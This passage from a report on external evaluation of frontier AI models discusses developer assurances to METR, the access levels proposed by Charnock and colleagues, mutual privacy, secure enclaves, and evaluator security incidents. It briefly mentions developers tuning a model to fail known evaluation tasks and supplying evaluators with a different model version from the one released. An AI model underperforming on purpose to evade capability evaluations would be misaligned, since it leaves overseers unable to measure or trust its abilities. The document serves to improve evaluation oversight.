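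### Taking the developer's word

An outside evaluator can ask the developer to confirm the facts that the evaluator's conclusions depend on. METR did this in 2025 with an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Sato's list of redactions includes some details of the checklist, so the public can't read the full answers.

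METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what such a checklist can include. OpenAI told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results
- it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance"

Under the promise to share techniques, METR should have received any scaffold OpenAI had that made the model far better at METR's tasks. METR could then use the technique without publishing it. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, which suggests that developers can share at least some practical knowledge this way.

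The wording still leaves room for a large elicitation gap, however. "Known" excludes techniques that OpenAI had not tried on the model. "Drastically" is vague, and a developer might decide in good faith that a scaffold raising a score from 40% to 55% doesn't qualify. An assurance like this can bring an evaluator closer to what the developer knows, but the evaluator can't tell from it how much capability the developer failed to elicit.

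METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true without verifying them. The statements still have some value, because a specific false statement is riskier for a company than saying nothing. An employee might contradict it, or a later paper might show that the company already had a much better method. Vague statements carry less of this risk, so an evaluator should ask for figures where it can. "We know of no method that raises this score by more than 5 points" would be much more informative than a statement that no known method would raise it drastically.

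Follow-up questions also make assurances more useful. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. A developer can prepare careful answers to a written checklist, but an employee asked to explain how the team reached them may reveal an assumption nobody had written down.

### Letting evaluators do their own elicitation

Evaluators with enough access to a model may not need to see the developer's method, because they can try to beat its results. Suppose the model solves 55 of the 100 exercises with the developer's secret scaffold, and 70 with an outside team's method. The developer's method was clearly not good enough, even if it looked impressive to a reviewer. If the outside team gets only 50, the result is slightly reassuring, but the team may have had less time or skill than the developer.

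The EU's code of practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define exactly what that means. To clarify this, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels, each adding to the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's methods | Time |
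|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask it questions, read its reasoning, test helpful-only and partly trained versions, and turn off the filters on its inputs and outputs | The system prompt, the tools the model can use, and brief assertions about the developer's own tests and elicitation | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data, change how it chooses each token, and see how likely it thought each token was | The settings used to run it, and a detailed description of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
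| AL3 | Study and alter its internal signals, and fine-tune it with their own training objectives | The design of the scaffold, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

An evaluator at AL1 can prompt and scaffold the model freely, and refusals shouldn't interfere. AL2 mainly adds fine-tuning, which matters because Hofstätter and colleagues found hidden abilities that only fine-tuning could recover. Seeing the model's output probabilities also makes some tests quicker. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly only 1% of the time, an evaluator can read that probability directly instead of asking the question hundreds of times. This helps less with a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target responds.

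Evaluators don't see the developer's scaffold below AL3, so a company that doesn't want to reveal it could offer AL2 and let them build their own. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that a company worried about disclosing information could give deeper access to the model instead. This suits a capable evaluator with plenty of time, but not a small team that needs the whole month to build a scaffold almost as good as the developer's.

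Deeper access also has risks. An evaluator that fine-tunes a model may produce a dangerous version of it, and someone could steal the data or the results. Token probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting who has access and recording what those people do. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading developers today.

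Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards in the EU code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They based this on public information and acknowledge that others could read the code differently. Some evaluators have had less time than AL1 provides for. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is enough to run an existing test, but seldom enough to read the transcripts, fix the failures and try again. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full AL3-style access to a closed model's internals.

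Even AL3 doesn't give evaluators everything a developer has. An outside team might be able to fine-tune the model but lack the training system, computing power and experience that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. The developer could help by using its own system to train the model on the evaluator's data, then giving the evaluator access to the resulting model.

Readers also need to know that the evaluator tested the right model. In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn that a developer could give evaluators one version and customers another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would let people match test results to a released model without learning how the developer built it.

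### Protecting secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside testing needs "mutual privacy", which protects the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, and that existing arrangements mostly protect developers. They say a mutual privacy problem exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each need some information that the other wants to keep private.

An evaluator may need to understand a developer's secret scaffold, which the developer is reluctant to show. The developer may also want to monitor how the evaluator uses a helpful-only model, in case someone misuses it, but this could expose test questions that the evaluator is reluctant to share.

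Evaluators want to keep their questions out of later models' training data, but this is hard when every question passes through the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version because the organisers wanted to protect the fully private questions.

Bucknall and colleagues say evaluators may need to keep their methods private as well as their questions. A developer that knew an evaluator's method could tune its model against it, just as it could tune a model to fail known tasks. An evaluator could make this harder by keeping some methods, such as its scaffolds, private until after the test, but it would then be asking the public to trust a secret method of its own.

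Secure enclaves might eventually let both sides keep their materials secret. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program while hiding its contents from the computer's owner. In principle, the developer could put in its scaffold, the evaluator could put in its exercises, and both would see only the score. This would show that the score was genuine, but it would not rule out a better scaffold. It would also hide the transcripts that evaluators need to find spurious failures, unless the two sides agreed to release some. Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

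For now, developers mostly have to rely on evaluators' rules and security. In a February 2026 description of its confidentiality measures, METR says it sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Only the people working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and keep a private copy of the code they use to test it. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns them that saying it has no access to a model, or betting on a public prediction market, can reveal something.

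These rules also limit what METR's staff can tell the public. When they comment on a developer, they have to use public information, and they should avoid sweeping statements such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this". If a METR employee knew that a developer had a much better scaffold than its published tests suggested, they couldn't hint at this in an interview. Developers would probably share less without these rules, but the rules also mean that the public can't treat METR's silence as reassurance.

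Good rules don't remove the risk of a leak. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, thieves stole a key after a researcher put an AI-written program with a security flaw on a personal cloud computer, and they used the key for three weeks before METR noticed. In May, attackers repeatedly probed METR's public systems. A bug in one of them could have exposed unpublished data, in which METR had accidentally included some answers from sensitive models.

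METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems. But a developer still has reason to fear that its best scaffold could leak if it hands it over. Letting reviewers read the code on the developer's premises would reduce this risk and still let them judge the method.

### What the public has to trust

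The four approaches ask readers to trust different people about different things.

| Approach | What readers can see | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a public method | Two scores for the same model | The developer ran both methods fairly |
| Confidential review | The reviewer's conclusions, and whatever evidence the developer lets it publish | The reviewer saw enough, could recognise a weak method, and was free to say so |
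| Developer's assurances | A list of statements, or a summary of them | The statements are true and leave out nothing important |
| Evaluators' own elicitation | A second team's results | The team had enough skill, time and access, and tested the right model |

Comparisons require the least trust, because outsiders can repeat part of the work once the model is public. They also take little extra work. A developer that has already built a secret scaffold and a set of exercises only needs to rerun the exercises with a public scaffold, so it has little excuse not to. Assurances take even less work, but readers have almost no way to check them.

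Comparisons and independent elicitation can prove that a secret method was too weak if another method gets a higher score. A reviewer can explain why it was weak and suggest what to try next, as METR did with ProtocolQA. A developer with a secret scaffold could publish a comparison and let a reviewer read a sample of transcripts. If the training method is secret, the developer could let outsiders test the retrained model and have a reviewer examine the training data.

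No approach can show that a method has reached the model's limit, so a developer still needs a safety margin. Outside results can help it choose one. If an independent team has beaten the developer's score by 15 points, a margin of 5 points is too small.
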